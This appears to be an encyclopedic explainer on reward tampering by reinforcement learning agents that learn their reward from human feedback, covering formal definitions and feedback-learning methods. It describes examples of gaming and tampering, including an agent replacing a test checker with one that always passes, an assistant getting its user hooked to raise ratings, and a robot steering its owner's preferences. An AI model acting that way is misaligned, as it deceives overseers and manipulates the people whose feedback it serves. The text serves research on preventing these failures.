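# Reward tampering in agents that learn and revise their reward function from human feedback

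## What it means for an agent to tamper with a learned reward

Reward tampering occurs when a reinforcement learning agent influences the process that produces its reward instead of doing the intended task. In reinforcement learning, a program learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward, which stands for something that somebody wants done. If the agent can influence how the reward is produced, it can earn a high reward without doing the task.

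Many agents learn a reward function from the people they work with and revise it as feedback arrives, instead of receiving a finished goal from their designers. Because those people help determine the reward, an agent may gain by influencing them, which is a particular form of reward tampering. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would have the agent judge every change by its current reward function, and others would have it treat feedback as evidence about a fixed reward that it cannot see. A third group works on protecting the way people give feedback, while a fourth doubts that human values are stable enough for any fixed target.

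### The agent, its two reward functions and its teammates

The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent receives a reward $R_t$ for each state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and its return is the total reward it collects over an episode (some versions give later rewards less weight). A standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

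All this assumes that the designer can write down a reward function that an agent maximises by doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and distinguishes two functions. The implemented reward function computes the reward the agent receives, and is usually a computer program and often a trained model. The intended reward function would score behaviour as the person wants it scored. The agent observes only the output of the implemented function.

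Researchers can compute the intended reward when they have built the whole world themselves. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of small test worlds laid out on grids, each world has a second score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers wanted. According to the notes to the released code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, designers can't compute such a score in real applications. There, the score exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and the designer has no more access to it than the agent does.

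This is largely why designers let people revise the implemented function. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out that Atari games come with a score, but answering email or running a business does not. For many such tasks, a person can judge a result more easily than produce it, so the designer can train a reward model, which predicts from human feedback how good a behaviour is, and use it as the implemented reward function. The first version will have errors that an agent can exploit. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model, and the score the model assigned kept climbing while the actual game score plummeted. If feedback had continued, the user could have spotted the exploit and corrected it. Revision is therefore a safety measure, but it also gives the agent a process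 it can influence.

A human teammate here means anyone who works with or supervises the agent and whose feedback changes its reward function. Examples include the owner of a household robot, a paid rater who compares two chatbot answers, and an engineer who releases a new version of the reward code. Feedback can take many forms besides ratings. Everitt and colleagues list preferences between stretches of behaviour, expert demonstrations, verbal instructions, complete reward functions, and the user's own actions, from which an agent can infer the user's goals. A bystander who cannot influence the reward function is not a teammate, however much the agent affects them.

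### Gaming and tampering

Reward hacking means getting reward in ways the designers did not intend. It covers reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly specified reward function without changing it, and reward tampering.

The Boat Race world is a simple example of gaming. The agent should do laps of a small track, but the implemented function rewards it for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also earn reward by stepping on and off a single arrow. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into text versions of the gridworlds. In one episode GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell into a two-cell loop after step 36 and carried on even though it had noted the back-and-forth in its written reasoning. Smaller open models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on the observed reward settled into the same loop. They ended with an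 observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, while completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50. In all these cases, the models exploited a flaw in the reward function without changing the function itself.

An agent tampers with a learned reward when it interferes with the process that produces the reward. Leike and colleagues name four places where it might do this: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observations the model scores, the code that implements the model, and the machine register that holds the resulting number. In the simplest cases, the agent can edit the code. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, includes a number puzzle in which the agent can edit both its solution and the file that tests it; the agent tampers by replacing the checking function with one that always reports a pass. An older word for this kind of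 behaviour is wireheading. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment as the biological precedent. Rats could stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through an electrode, and they pressed the button so eagerly that they forgot to eat and sleep.

Feedback tampering is reward tampering that influences the human feedback from which the reward function learns. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction ratings. Suppose the assistant gets the user hooked on games. The user's preferences become easier to predict, and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings go up. The user might never have endorsed this at the outset. But because every rating is sincere and the code is intact, feedback tampering is much harder to spot than an edited test file.

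The remaining kind is reward-input tampering, in which the agent feeds the reward function false information about the state of the world. In the Tomato Watering gridworld, an agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every plant appear watered. Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 in this environment but a hidden score of only 3.41, a gap they call consistent with exploiting the observations. Some of the gap may instead come from ignorance of the task, because their prompts did not tell the models what the goal was.

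The distinction between gaming and tampering matters in practice because the remedies differ. Leike and colleagues argue that a better reward model would in principle solve gaming. But a more accurate model does not stop an agent that can bypass or rewrite it. Designers may have to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback to prevent tampering.

The border between tampering and gaming is not sharp, and researchers draw it in different places. Everitt and colleagues call reward-input tampering a special kind of gaming, since the reward function is unchanged and only its input is false. DeepMind classified Tomato Watering as reward gaming, along with Boat Race. *RH-Detect* classifies overwriting the grading function as tampering but modifying the tests as "evaluation gaming", although designers presumably rely on both staying unchanged. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking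 into flawed reward signals and under-constrained environments, but grants that the line is fuzzy because rewards and constraints together specify a task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) sorts cases by whether the exploit happens at the level of features, representations, the evaluator or the environment.

One recent experiment, in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), separates gaming from tampering. The agent has artificial needs and receives reward for relieving them. Picking up a key relieves a need, so the agent can game the reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. The agent can also reset its needs to zero. Metoyer classes the reset as reward-input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, but not the function itself.

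### Why an ordinary decision process cannot show tampering

We can't tell from an MDP alone whether its best policy tampers with the reward, even if we know every state, transition probability and reward. Suppose some states differ only in the contents of a memory chip, and the rewards are higher when the chip holds one value than another. An agent that rewrites the chip to get the higher rewards solves the MDP well, because nothing in the formalism marks the chip as a reward function that the agent should have left alone.

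Kumar and colleagues trace the difficulty to the assumption that feedback is secure. In a standard MDP, the reward that the agent observes always equals the true reward, so corrupted feedback cannot occur. This reward both measures how well a policy performs the task and supplies the signal from which the agent learns. Kumar and colleagues separate these functions by using a true reward only for evaluation and a feedback signal that passes through a corruption function before reaching the agent. The corruption function's effect depends on the state of the world, which the agent can influence.

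Everitt and colleagues take a similar route and ask for two extra pieces of information. One must say which part of the world is the implemented reward function. They write its parameters at time $t$ as $\Theta_t$ and the intended parameters as $\Theta_*$, so that the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ and the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. The parameters change from step to step according to a probability distribution

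$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t),$$

which covers corrections by the user, who pulls $\Theta_t$ towards $\Theta_*$, as well as interference by the agent. One must also say which conditions the designers relied on when they expected the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually. Typically these include that the agent leaves alone the source code and the feedback. The agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

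On this definition, an agent can change its reward function without tampering. When it asks its user a question and updates on the answer, it changes its reward function as the designers wanted. An agent can also tamper without changing any parameters, by avoiding a correction that the designers were relying on. Reward-input tampering has the same structure. A robot that turns its head changes its camera image, and no designer would object. It tampers when it alters the relation between the world and the camera image beyond the range that the designers allowed for.

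Whether an agent has tampered with its reward depends on what its designers intended, which can be hard to determine. It is easy to state which changes to source code count as tampering. It is much harder to say which influences on a person's ratings the designers of a personal assistant meant to rule out, and an assistant that works with someone for months will inevitably influence their ratings.

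### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition with a gridworld small enough to work through by hand. It contains an agent, a wall, a goal area, one diamond and two rocks. The agent pushes objects by walking into them. The user wants diamonds but no rocks in the goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks there.

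The implemented reward function sits inside the world, as two tiles on the floor. Each tile holds a parameter, and the observed reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

A parameter flips between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on its tile. Another tile represents the user. When the agent visits it, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The correction is needed because the function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The designers rely on the agent not to walk around the user or step on the parameter tiles.

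The table gives the rewards per step once the objects are in place, taking the goal area to have room for all three.

| What the agent does | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, brings in the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, brings in the diamond anyway | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, brings in both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
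| Sets both parameters to +1, brings in everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that does the task as intended observes a reward of 1 per step. With both parameters at +1, it observes $1 + 2 = 3$, while the intended reward falls to $1 - 2 = -1$. The agent can reach this state by flipping one parameter in either of two ways. It can walk around the user to keep the rock parameter at its mistaken +1 and flip the diamond parameter, or it can accept the correction and then flip the rock parameter back.

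Moving two extra objects takes time, but not enough to matter in a long episode. Suppose tampering delays the agent by $k$ steps, during which it receives no reward, and an honest agent would have had $n$ steps left with the diamond in place. The honest agent then receives $n$ and the tampering agent $3(n-k)$, so tampering yields more reward when $n$ exceeds $1.5k$. For a ten-step delay, that means any $n$ above 15. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that an optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. This conclusion describes the best policy but doesn't establish whether a learning algorithm would find it.

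The agent in the third row of the table never touches a parameter tile and only avoids the user, yet it does worse on the intended measure than the agent that flips a switch. Leaving the reward function alone does not make an agent better when the function is wrong and someone is available to fix it.

The version that DeepMind released as code differs from this example in that its main level has three rocks, the parameters start at their correct values, and there is no user tile. The incentive to tamper is of the same kind but somewhat larger. With both switches at +1 and all four objects in the goal area, the agent would observe a reward of 4 per step, while the intended reward is −2. Without a user, the code can represent an agent that interferes with a good reward function, but not one that avoids having a bad one corrected. The latter is the part of the example closest to learning from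 a teammate.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of what affects what in a decision problem, because working through every policy by hand is impractical for anything larger than a toy problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one node to another means that the first may causally affect the second. Dotted arrows into the decisions show what information the agent has when it decides.

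An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises its observed reward. Influence in a diagram runs only along the arrows, so an agent can gain by influencing a variable only if a path leads from an action through that variable to a reward. In rocks and diamonds, one such path runs from the first action through the next state of the world to the reward, as when the agent pushes the diamond into the goal area and the reward goes up. Another runs from the same action through the reward parameters to the reward. The user cares about states of the world and hardly ever about the parameters themselves, so the designers want all the reward to come through the state of the world. But a standard agent adds up reward regardless of which path produced it. Most designs meant to prevent tampering cut the path through the parameters.

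This reading rests on a theorem. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an incentive to control a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to a reward. Their example is a recommender system rewarded for clicks. The posts it chooses shape the user's opinions, which affect clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to shape opinions, for instance by making users more emotional and thus more predictable. If the designers instead reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, the user's later opinions no longer affect the reward, and the incentive disappears. This works only as long as the predictions reflect the user's original preferences and not the effects of earlier posts.

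Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means only that at least one set of numbers compatible with the arrows produces it. An arrow means that one thing can depend on another, though in a particular world it may not. For example, if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the path through the parameters is still there, but an agent gains nothing by using it. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it cannot prove that one exists. It also does not show how strong an incentive is, which may be what a designer choosing between two imperfect systems most needs to know.

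Ruling out an incentive to tamper depends on the causal diagram being accurate. Every missing arrow is an assumption about the world, and if the agent has a route to the parameters that the diagram omits, the proof does not apply to its actual situation. An incentive is also different from an intention. *Agent Incentives* examines whether the best policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable; *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) contrasts this with the reasons for which an agent chose its policy. A trained system that falls well short of optimal may never use a path of influence that is open to it. An agent with no incentive to influence a variable may also influence it as a side effect. For example, the redesigned recommender gains nothing by changing its users' opinions, but what it shows them may still change those opinions.

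## How an agent revises its reward function from a teammate's feedback

The formal definition of tampering represents revision as a single step, a probability distribution over the next reward parameters. In practice, a person presses a key, picks the better of two video clips, pushes a robot's arm or writes a sentence of advice, and an algorithm turns that signal into a change in those parameters. The main methods interpret the signal differently, which affects how an agent could gain by influencing it.

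| What the person supplies | What the algorithm changes | When |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or blame, read as samples of a reward function | A model of the person's feedback | Within seconds |
| Praise or blame, read as a verdict on current behaviour | The policy itself | Within seconds |
| A choice between two clips of behaviour | A reward model | Throughout training, or in batches |
| A demonstration or a physical correction | The probabilities of candidate reward functions | After each one |
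| Advice in words | The code of the reward function | Between training runs |

### Praise and blame

The simplest design uses the person's signal as reward and lets an ordinary algorithm maximise the total. The agent can then game the signal. For example, if a trainer praises a robot for approaching a door, the robot can back away and approach again to collect more praise. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that such loops came up often in early experiments, and that researchers came to treat feedback as a comment on behaviour instead of a quantity to accumulate.

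TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) is an early method of this kind. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, gave trainers one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent keeps a model $\hat H(s,a)$ of the feedback it expects for action $a$ in state $s$. When feedback $h$ arrives, the agent moves its prediction part of the way towards it:

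$$\hat H(s,a) \leftarrow \hat H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,h - \hat H(s,a)\,],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size between 0 and 1. (This is the simplest form. Knox and Stone adjusted the weights of a linear model, so that feedback on one situation carried over to similar ones.) Silence changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or left. The agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted feedback in its present state.

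A TAMER agent doesn't add up future feedback. Knox and Stone argue that it doesn't need to, because the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it. In one of their two test tasks, a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can respond, so the algorithm spread each feedback signal over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. In the other task, Tetris, nine trainers got their agents to clear an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. One conventional learning algorithm had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, although other methods cleared hundreds of thousands after far more practice.

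Because a TAMER agent is shortsighted, it has no reason to tamper with feedback by making its trainer easier to please later. It will still learn to do whatever wins immediate approval, including things that only look good.

TAMER also treats feedback as a fixed function of the state and the action. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people on Amazon's crowdwork site to train a virtual dog, which was supposed to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green cells. They scripted the dog to behave badly, acceptably or well for two rounds, depending on the group, and to take the same acceptable detour in the third. Participants rated the first step of that detour on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 when the dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 when it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 when it had behaved well. People therefore praised or blamed the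 same action depending on the dog's earlier behaviour.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this result, reads feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return expected from taking action $a$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return expected from following $\pi$ throughout. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2. An agent that almost always takes the worst action deserves praise of about +1 when it tries the middle one. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of −1 and deserves blame. Praise for the best action fades towards zero as the agent adopts it, much as a teacher stops praising a pupil for something that has become routine.

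The fit with the dog experiment is only rough. A dog that repeats its earlier behaviour has an advantage of about zero, but participants in the "acceptable" group gave clearly negative marks. They may have been comparing the dog with the ideal route as well as with its own past behaviour.

COACH feeds the signal directly into the policy. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $f$ for the feedback, the update is

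$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

which makes the action just taken more likely if $f$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The difference from TAMER shows up when a trainer gives weak praise. Say a TAMER agent predicts feedback of 8 for staying put and 5 for moving forward, and correctly stays put. The trainer rewards it with a single press worth 1. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying falls to $8 + 0.5(1-8) = 4.5$, and next time the agent moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a real wheeled robot. With COACH, any praise for staying would have strengthened it. The robot learned all five of their test behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, though the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to teach it.

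*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) combined COACH with neural networks and taught agents simple Minecraft tasks in 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) showed that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it weights early and late feedback in an episode equally, even when the task discounts later rewards. The paper also proved that COACH converges with the discount added, provided the trainer consistently signals either immediate reward, agreement with a target policy, or advantage.

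A COACH agent has no reward function to rewrite, but the person's feedback still determines the policy it learns. Removing the reward function therefore removes one target for tampering but leaves the feedback open to it.

### Choosing between two behaviours

Live scoring demands constant attention, and people find it hard to score consistently. It is often easier to say which of two things is better. Researchers usually model such a choice with the Boltzmann formula, which for two options has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(A)$ is the total reward that a candidate reward function $r$ assigns to behaviour $A$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

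$$P(A \succ B \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost never err. For a given $\beta$, the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

An agent can use the formula in reverse to learn from a choice. Suppose it considers two reward functions equally likely. Under $r_1$, behaviour $A$ is worth 2 more than $B$; under $r_2$, it is worth 2 less. The person picks $A$, and $\beta = 1$. The probability of this choice is $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ under $r_1$ and about 0.12 under $r_2$. By Bayes' rule,

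$$P(r_1 \mid A \succ B) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.12} \approx 0.88.$$

A second, independent choice of the same kind would raise the posterior for $r_1$ to about 0.98. The result depends on the rival hypothesis as well as on the reward difference of 2. If $r_2$ had rated the two behaviours equally, it would have given the person's choice probability 0.5, and the posterior for $r_1$ after the first choice would have been only 0.64. The calculation also assumes that the choice reflects the person's values. If the agent has talked the person into choosing $A$, it becomes just as confident in $r_1$.

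When a neural network replaces the two candidates, the algorithm adjusts the network until it gives high probability to the choices people made. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acted and learned to maximise the reward that the model predicted. A second process sent pairs of clips of the agent's recent behaviour, each one or two seconds long, to paid contractors, who chose the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. A third refitted the reward model to all comparisons collected so far, and the agent continued with the new version. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per pair. For tasks in simulated robotics and Atari games, between 30 minutes and five hours of human time was enough, and the contractors compared less than 1% of what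 the agent did.

Christiano and colleagues changed the basic scheme so that the agent trusts a single answer less. They assumed a 10% chance that a contractor responded at random, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. In the worked example, this lowers the posterior from 0.88 to 0.84, and no single choice can shift the odds by more than a factor of 19. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the data and asked contractors about the clips on which the models disagreed most. This way of choosing clips was crude, and it made results worse on some tasks.

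Inferring the rewards of single steps from comparisons of clips is still a problem in recent work. A comparison constrains only the total reward of each clip, so a model that assigns 3 and −1 to two successive steps fits as well as one that assigns 1 and 1. But the agent learns from the rewards of individual steps. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch severely degrades learning. They update the policy from whole clips instead and get better results on simulated robots. *SP3O* (2026) drops the reward model altogether. It samples pairs of clips from a reference copy of the policy, obtains preferences between them and computes the policy update from those preferences. As with COACH, there is no learned reward function to corrupt, though the comparisons can still be corrupted.

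### Demonstrations and corrections

The Boltzmann formula isn't limited to two clips. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies it to many kinds of human behaviour by asking what else the person could have done. Let $C$ be the set of options open to the person, and let $\psi(c)$ be the robot behaviour that option $c$ stands for. Then

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}},$$

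and Bayes' rule updates the probability of each reward function as before. For a demonstration, $C$ contains every path the person could have shown. A correction is a push on the robot's arm while it moves, so $C$ contains all the pushes the person could have given, and $\psi$ turns a push into the planned path bent in that direction. A spoken instruction stands for all the behaviours that comply with it, each with equal weight.

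A single demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because the person chose it over more alternatives. In an example with ten possible paths and $\beta = 1$, the demonstrated path is worth 2 more than each of the other nine under $r_1$ and 2 less under $r_2$. The person would demonstrate it with probability 0.45 under $r_1$ and 0.015 under $r_2$, so with equal prior odds, the posterior for $r_1$ is about 0.97.

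This advantage disappears if the algorithm assumes the wrong set of options. Someone may be too clumsy with a joystick to show the path they most want a robot arm to take. If the algorithm includes that path in $C$, it will treat their failure to choose it as evidence that they don't prefer it. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because some behaviour is too hard for people to demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape.

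Inference of this kind also assumes that the person already knows what they want. The standard example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models the person and the robot as partners pursuing a reward known only to the person. Tao, Bowman and colleagues (2020) studied goals that are vague at first in *Forming Real-World Human-Robot Cooperation for Tasks with General Goal*. Their 15 participants each shared control of a tilting board with a robot and tried to bring a ball to rest somewhere safe. They knew roughly which area felt comfortable but had no exact spot in mind. After each episode, the robot recomputed its reward function from the ball's path, giving credit to places where the ball had spent more time, and then updated its policy. Tao and colleagues report that people settled on a goal faster with this method than with a fixed policy or with Bayesian inference alone.

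However, the ball's path depends on the robot's tilting as well as the person's, so a robot that keeps the ball in one corner can raise its own estimate of how much the person likes that corner. Tao and colleagues reasonably want the robot to help the person make up their mind, but the update doesn't distinguish this help from the robot making the decision by itself.

### Advice that rewrites the reward code

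Language models allow a more direct route, since they can write a reward function as a program and edit it in response to advice. The best-documented example is *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), a system for training teams of robots. A language model splits the task into subtasks and writes reward code for the first. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robots on this code. A vision-language model then uses snapshots and measurements of the result to judge whether the robots succeeded. If they didn't, it examines how each component of the reward changed during training and writes advice in plain language. Another language model edits the code based on this advice, and training starts again, for up to three rounds of revision.

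In one example, two robot arms had to lift a pot by 5 centimetres while keeping it level, but they never lifted it high enough. The adviser concluded that the reward for lifting was too weak relative to the reward for balance. It recommended rewarding the height itself instead of its square, raising the lifting weight from 80 to 200, and halving the balance weight from 2 to 1. After these changes, the arms lifted the pot. If the code measures height in metres, the squared term gave a reward of only $80 \times 0.05^2 = 0.2$ for reaching the target, while the new term gave $200 \times 0.05 = 10$.

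Revision made a large difference on the full pot-lifting task, where Choi and colleagues report an average success rate of 95% for CRAFT, against 25% for a system that planned subtasks in a similar way but never revised its rewards. Both averages cover only the best three of five attempts, which inflates them. When two four-legged robots had to pass through a gate, an older system that revises rewards without splitting up the task did slightly better than CRAFT, with 83% against 78%.

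The adviser in CRAFT is a model, but a person could write the same kind of advice. Written advice can convey much more than a key press or a choice between clips, because the adviser can describe the fault and suggest a fix. Mistakes can also do more damage, because one wrong sentence can change the reward in every state. Choi and colleagues checked 35 of the vision-language model's verdicts and found 30 correct. In all five errors, the model judged a success to be a failure, which led only to extra training. It passed none of the 23 real failures, but with so small a sample, the true rate of passing failures could be as high as about 12%. The model also relied more on the numerical measurements than on the images, so it could miss faults visible only in the images.

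### How people actually give feedback

All these methods depend on a model of the person, and the classic evidence against the simplest model comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006). Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. She learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action. The algorithm treated the participants' signals as ordinary reward. Participants could send a score between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse. They could also attach a score to a particular object, but they didn't know that the algorithm ignored which object they chose. The researchers described the scores as feedback and told participants they could not tell Sophie what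 to do.

Many people tried to tell Sophie what to do next anyway. Feedback in the usual sense would have been about the object she had just used, but for eight people, fewer than half of the scores for objects were. Stronger evidence is that 15 of the 18 people gave rewards for the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. No correct step had led to this situation, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted positive scores there as guidance about what to pick up next.

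Participants also gave more positive rewards than negative ones, with an average of 69.8% positive. Sophie's improvement cannot explain this, because most people already favored praise in the first quarter of training, when she was still doing badly. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people may have stopped punishing her because she showed no immediate reaction.

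Participants changed how they gave feedback as they came to understand the learner. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire and give less feedback, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and for many people it approached or passed one by the third quarter. Participants said they had realised their feedback was working, even though the effect appeared only later. Many also tried scoring objects at first but stopped when they noticed it made no difference. Despite these habits, all but one of the 18 participants succeeded in teaching Sophie to bake the cake.

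Both TAMER and COACH mishandle guidance about future actions, because they assign every signal to something the agent has already done. Praise meant as "pick up the bowl" reinforces whatever Sophie did a moment earlier. Comparison methods avoid this confusion, but only because a person choosing between two finished clips can't give guidance. People can give guidance in written advice or through a separate channel. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes systems in which the user points at an object and the agent then tries actions that lead to it, without changing the reward function.

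A bias towards praise does the most damage when the algorithm adds up the signals, since an agent that receives a small bonus at every step gains by prolonging the task. A constant bonus is harmless in TAMER, where only the ranking of actions matters, and it also cancels out of the average COACH update. But generous trainers probably withhold blame rather than add a constant, and a TAMER agent needs blame to try anything new, because it repeats the action with the highest predicted feedback until disapproval lowers that prediction below another action's. Comparisons between clips largely remove the bias, because the person has to prefer one clip unless they call a tie.

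Feedback habits that change over time are harder for any method to handle. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they chose a learning rule that could adapt to the change. COACH accounts for one kind of change, the shift in the person's baseline as the policy improves. The Bayesian methods usually keep $\beta$ and the reward function fixed. Christiano and colleagues fitted their model to old and new comparisons together, which implicitly assumes that a contractor would judge the first day's clips the same way on the last day.

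It is unclear whether trainers give more or less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues cite several experiments in which feedback decreased, but in Sophie's kitchen it increased. The stage of training may explain the difference. Thomaz and colleagues found the increase while Sophie was still learning, whereas most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent any further.

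### Learning the reward first, or while acting

Any of these signals can enter in one of two ways. In two-stage learning, people provide a set of feedback $D$, the algorithm fits reward parameters $\hat\theta$ to it, and the agent then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(S_t; \hat\theta)\Big].$$

Nothing the agent does at this point can alter $\hat\theta$. In online learning the agent acts while its reward function is still being learned. The parameters at time $t$ depend on the feedback received by then, and this depends on what the agent has done, so the quantity to maximise becomes

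$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(S_t; \theta_t)\Big], \qquad \theta_t = \text{fit}(D_t), \qquad D_t \text{ depends on } A_1, \dots, A_{t-1}.$$

As in rocks and diamonds, an action can now raise the total reward by changing either the state of the world or the reward parameters. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the person's feedback in this setting as an optimisation target.

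Consider a cleaning robot whose owner has yet to decide between a quick tidy and a thorough one. The quick standard is easier to meet and would earn the robot 5 per room, while the thorough one would earn it 2. If the owner is equally likely to settle on either, the robot expects 3.5 per room. Now suppose that it can raise the chance of the quick standard to 80% by showing off a quick tidy in the room where it looks best. Its expected reward rises to $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 4.4$ per room, a gain of 18 over the next 20 rooms, without any improvement in its cleaning. A two-stage robot cannot make this gain, since the owner gave all the feedback before it began to optimise. (The first stage is safe only if the robot that collects the feedback isn't already working towards a high score in the second.)

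In two-stage learning, as with the frozen Atari reward model, no one corrects the reward model's errors once optimisation starts. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated an agent that learned to reach a green square while a caregiver rewarded it, then continued without the caregiver. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the square. An agent that had trained a model of the caregiver's rewards, and now used it to reward itself, kept reaching the square as well as before. But when Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on only a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to move in loops that the model scored highly. Its internal reward rose while it reached the square less and less often.

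Christiano and colleagues saw the same weakness when they collected all the comparisons at the start. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent behaved bizarrely. That experiment may overstate the problem for today's language models, because training often penalises them for straying far from their original behaviour, which limits how much they can exploit a bad reward model.

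Many systems fall between the two extremes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a common cycle in which the algorithm collects behaviour, gathers preferences, fits the reward model, trains the policy and repeats. CRAFT follows a similar cycle, with the reward code fixed during each training run. Each round works like two-stage learning, but over several rounds the system becomes a slow form of online learning, because the behaviour from one round shapes the feedback that defines the next. Errors can also build up across revisions, even if the agent never tries to influence anyone.

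An agent that learns its reward function online can gain reward by influencing its teammates, but it has an incentive to do so only if it counts the reward that later versions of that function will assign. A TAMER agent lacks this incentive because it considers only the next feedback signal. An agent that plans over weeks could also lack it, if it evaluated the whole future with its current reward function.

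## Judging every change by the current reward function

Under current-reward optimisation, the agent still plans ahead, but it scores every predicted future with the reward function it has now and ignores the rewards that later versions of the function will give.

Suppose an agent is choosing its action at step $k$ of an episode that lasts $m$ steps. A standard agent maximises the expected value of the first sum below, and a current-reward agent maximises the expected value of the second:

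$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The two sums differ only in the subscript on $\Theta$. The second sum uses the parameters from before the action, so the agent can raise the total only by changing the state of the world.

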